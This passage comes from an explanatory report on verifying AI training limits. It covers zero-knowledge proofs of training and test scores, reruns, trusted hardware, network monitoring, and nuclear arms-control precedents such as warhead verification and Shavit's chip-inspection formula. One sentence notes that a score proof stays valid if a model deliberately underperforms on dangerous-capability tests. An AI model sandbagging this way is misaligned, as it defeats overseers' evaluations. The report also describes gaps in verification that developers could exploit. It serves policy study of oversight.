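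zkLLMPoT proves a test score, in an order that stops the developer from preparing for the test. The verifier chooses the type of test and the acceptable range of scores. The developer commits to the weights, and only then does the verifier reveal the test texts. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score. The same method can compare a model's performance on two groups of people, or check whether it finds a particular text suspiciously easy to predict, a sign that the text was in its training data.

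Liang and colleagues timed only the main operations, which took 131 seconds to prove for one text on the 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving a benchmark of 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one chip, however long the model had been trained. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving every training step. Its method shows that a model is close to the mathematical optimum for its data, which suits simple models with a single best solution.

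A proof of a model's test score does not show how the developer trained the model, and it would still be valid if the model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The proof also covers a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so the verifier needs some assurance that the deployed model behaves in the same way.

Proofs of a model's output have similar gaps. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider could choose a large model's weights so that it does no more than a much smaller model, and the proof would still be valid. They also found that the version of zkLLM's code they had reworked for their tests accepted altered weights, because it did not tie the weights' values to the claim. Machine-checked proof software like SRI's is meant to prevent this kind of error.

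Claims about training data can rely on sampling. In the 2026 design, the prover opens randomly chosen documents inside the proof and runs a public classifier on them, so the verifier learns what share of the documents was flagged without reading them. If the classifier flags none of 300 documents, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that it would flag less than 1 percent of the whole collection. But sampling cannot show that one particular file is absent.

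### How much of this comes from SIEVE?

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented Mystique, the system closest to SIEVE's approach, sixteen months after the programme began. Like the proofs DARPA asked for, Mystique lets the prover and verifier exchange many messages. The system took 28 minutes to prove how a secret image classifier with more than 100 layers had labelled a secret image, or 5 minutes if the classifier was public. Converting the model for the proof reduced its accuracy by 0.02 percent.

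Two of Mystique's authors later worked on proofs of training. Jonathan Katz co-wrote the Kaizen paper, and Xiao Wang co-wrote the one by Tan and colleagues. These connections do not show that SIEVE funded any of the work. Matching a contract number in a paper's acknowledgements to a SIEVE award, such as HR001120C0084 or HR001120C0085 (both listed on HigherGov), would settle that.

### Reruns and trusted hardware

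The main alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs are to rerun samples of the work in isolation, as in Shavit's trusted cluster, or to rely on trusted execution environments. MIRI's system overview makes isolated reruns its "tentative plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs its plan B. Both plans draw random samples from records that the prover has already committed to, so they differ mainly in how they keep the samples secret. A rerun takes about as much computing as the original work, but it relies on guards, inspections and cross-checks between computers. A zero-knowledge proof replaces much of this with mathematics but takes thousands of times as much computing.

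MIRI wants a system that can be in place within weeks or months and adds less than 10 percent, ideally less than 1 percent, to the cost of the monitored hardware. The 2026 design might meet the cost limit, but it cannot be in place that soon while its central proof is missing.

Trusted execution environments are fast, but every party has to trust the chip's manufacturer. MIRI thinks rival states are unlikely to have that trust, since neither can be sure that a manufacturer would resist pressure from a foreign government or even its own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing new chips for the purpose would take six to ten years. Xia and colleagues describe a system that combines existing hardware with sampling. It commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later reruns random blocks in a trusted execution environment, which adds 11 to 36 percent to the cost of training.

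All these methods must handle innocent mismatches. Chips make errors without warning, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a value is wrong, but not whether the error was deliberate. MIRI therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failed check.

### Runs that nobody declares

A proof covers only the runs a company discloses, however fast the proof is. The company could prove every step of one run and carry out a forbidden, undisclosed run elsewhere.

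Monitoring the network closes part of this gap. In the 2026 design, a hidden run spread across the monitored servers would produce traffic that could not have come from the declared run. But the devices cannot monitor traffic between chips inside a server, so they could miss a job small enough to fit on a single server.

MIRI adds physical guards and an accounting of the site's resources, and relies on deterrence for the rest. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state that is caught would lose twenty times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 5 percent is enough to deter it, but the chance is zero at a site the verifier does not know about.

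## How did arms control shape these proposals?

Proposals for AI verification try to solve a dilemma that arms inspectors have long faced. An inspection that reveals enough to prove that a state is complying with an agreement may also reveal enough to make that state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

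In one model of arms control, one state could secretly arm, and the other could respond by arming too or going to war. An agreement would save both states money, but only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating that it deters it. Monitoring must also not give the monitoring state so large a military advantage that it would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

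After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

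A zero-knowledge proof is attractive because it could raise the chance of catching a cheat without revealing anything else. For AI, the secrets to protect include model weights, which a rival could copy and use immediately. But the proof would protect only the information that goes into it. Inspectors and registers of chips would still reveal where a state's data centres are and how much computing power it has.

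### A zero-knowledge protocol for warheads

Arms control researchers had already borrowed zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography. Past treaties limited missiles and bombers because there was no reliable way to verify that a state had dismantled its warheads, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. An inspector who measured a warhead directly could learn its design. A machine could take the measurement and display only "valid" or "invalid", but the warhead's owner might rig it, or the inspector might use it to spy.

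*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that never records the sensitive measurement. It compares each inspected item with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. A beam of neutrons passes through the item and forms bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. Denser parts block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally reveal the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with just enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total.

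Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and a genuine warhead adds 300 bubbles to one detector and 800 to another. The owner preloads them with 700 and 200, so both end at 1,000. If a fake adds 500 bubbles to the first detector instead of 300, that detector ends at 1,200 and the inspector notices. Actual counts vary a little by chance, but the variation follows the same pattern for every genuine warhead, so it also reveals nothing.

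The owner could cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. The inspector therefore randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the inspected item. A cheating owner has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, as in the coin-flip protocol described earlier. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds.

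In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the central idea on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. An arrangement identical to the reference produced counts that were flat to within the expected noise. Three of four altered arrangements stood out clearly. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was borderline, because a genuine item would give a result that unusual about 1.3 percent of the time.

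### Why the inspector must trust the reference

The protocol shows that the items are alike, but not that any of them is a warhead. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that the items could all match an empty container. Glaser acknowledged in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) that inspectors "just need to know that one warhead is good". The inspector could choose a warhead from a deployed missile as the reference, but would then need to be sure that nobody swapped it between inspections.

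The Sandia team also found that the comparison with cryptography "breaks down quickly". A computer can repeat a small challenge many times in little time, while one neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. Mistakes can also reveal secrets. If the beam never came on, for example, the detectors would show the owner's entire preload.

Proofs of training also need separate evidence of what the chips actually ran, which serves a purpose similar to that of a reference warhead. This evidence could be Shavit's weight snapshots or the record of network traffic in the June 2026 design, and the verifier has to trust the devices that produce it.

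### What the 2020 report took from arms control

An appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* discusses arms control for military AI, especially autonomous weapons. No outside authority can force states to obey a treaty, so they mostly rely on the threat that others will respond in kind. The appendix gives four conditions that make success more likely:

1. There is a clear line between banned and permitted weapons.
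2. The weapon seems more horrible than it is militarily useful.
3. States can make sure that others are complying.
4. The agreement needs only a few states to work.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help with the third condition, but they would not make a weapon less useful or reduce the number of states needed. The appendix gives reasons for doubt about AI, because the technology is widely available and has many uses, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses is hard to draw. According to the appendix, broad bans are likely to fail, but bans on particular military uses could work.

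Its most influential idea for compute verification is that hardware is "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can perform only a known number of operations per second, and inspectors can count and track chips, whereas data, code and models can be copied at almost no cost. According to a footnote, this discussion is exploratory and there are major practical difficulties.

### Shavit's nuclear comparisons

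Shavit turned that idea into a design, using the Non-Proliferation Treaty as his main precedent. The same kinds of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so states needed a way to permit one use and detect the other. The treaty gave this job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By Shavit's count, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while 33 have nuclear power. He proposes a similar international body to monitor chip production and keep the register of chips.

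His precedent for random inspections is START, a series of treaties under which Russia let American inspectors check its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. That precedent has since weakened. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the latest of these treaties.

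### How many inspections would it take?

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. They need to find only one that holds a snapshot from a forbidden run. For a 30-day period, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect, s, is:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the desired chance of catching a violation, H is the number of operations at which a run counts as large, and a is the number of operations a chip performs per day. T is the period in days, C is the number of chips the prover owns, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

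Take a run that needs 115,000 chip-days, a prover with 100,000 chips, one snapshot every ten days on average, and a target of 90 percent:

1. To finish in 30 days, the run needs at least 3,833 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total.
2. Each of those chips takes three snapshots on average, and has a 95 percent chance of taking at least one.
3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6 percent chance of holding evidence.
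4. The chance that every inspected chip lacks evidence falls to 10 percent after about 62 inspections.

That makes about 755 inspections a year. Shavit's table gives 771, apparently because it uses an approximation for the second logarithm. Training more slowly on fewer chips would barely help a cheater, because inspectors would have more months to find one of the chips. But the formula applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Snapshots from before a run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, since the prover could have stopped there.

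By the same formula, cutting inspections from 62 to 31 per period lowers the chance of catching the run from 90 to 68 percent. Negotiators have argued over this kind of number before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor from abroad.

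Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100, and a training run of about 10^25 operations. Detecting such a run would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

An update for 2026 has to rely on assumptions, because there is no complete public register of chips and developers often keep the size of their training runs secret. The number of inspections depends almost entirely on the world's total computing power divided by the size of the training run. The table uses Shavit's total, equivalent to 30 million H100s, and a larger total of 100 million, and keeps his other assumptions.

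| Size of run to catch (operations) | Inspectors, 30 million H100s | Inspectors, 100 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2,300 | 7,600 |
| 10^25 | 230 | 760 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B, 2024) | 60 | 200 |
| 10^27 (assumed frontier run) | 2 | 8 |

Enforcing a limit close to the largest current training runs would take very few inspectors, while enforcing one well below Llama 3.1's training run could take many times the IAEA's staff. These estimates cover only chip inspections, not checking the transcripts or finding unregistered chips.

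### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A state that wants more bombs must produce more uranium or plutonium, but a trained model can be copied immediately. Shavit concedes that people could copy a forbidden model undetected and run it on consumer hardware, so finding the violation a month after training ends may be too late. He suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the limit so that inspectors can catch a run before it finishes. By his formula, halving the threshold would roughly double the number of inspections.

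Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If developers could build the same model with a tenth of the computation, inspectors would have to look for a run a tenth the size and would need about ten times the staff. Shavit replies that the most worrying runs will probably remain the largest ones. That is a reasonable answer for new abilities, but not for existing dangerous abilities that take less computation to reproduce every year.

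Another difference is that private companies own much of the hardware and use it mainly for civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Inspectors already work in the civilian nuclear industry, where they can measure how far uranium has been enriched. But Shavit says there is no easily observable difference between training a beneficial model and training a harmful one, so his design needs transcripts as well as a count of chips.

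The main reply to these objections is to control advanced chips, the part of AI that nobody can copy. Baker argues in a 2023 study, which Shavit cites, that inspectors could monitor advanced chip factories much as they monitor nuclear fuel production, for example with continuous video of key machines. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips at the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the same approach. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training computation and verify the limits by tracking chips.

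Other replies concern how strict verification needs to be. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, concludes from nuclear history that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. Shavit similarly warns that the strictest measures may make states less likely to comply. Panda also stresses precise definitions and recommends starting the technical work before an agreement looks politically likely. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group that included American and Chinese researchers, draws on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what they could verify together and where the limits lie.

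### What the 2026 calls for a slowdown ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately across the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The request is for "technical and governance tools" and does not favour any particular method.

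In September a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), he would support a complete pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Anthropic had also argued that a pause would require several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to "verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

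A freeze on AI training depends on finding undeclared runs, which zero-knowledge proofs cannot do. If rules instead slowed development by allowing training only up to a limit, these proofs could help each developer show that its declared runs comply without revealing its secrets.

Some calls focus on building these tools in advance. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, offers two models from nuclear history: Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped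 settle how to verify a treaty that the two countries signed in 1974 but did not bring into force until 1990.
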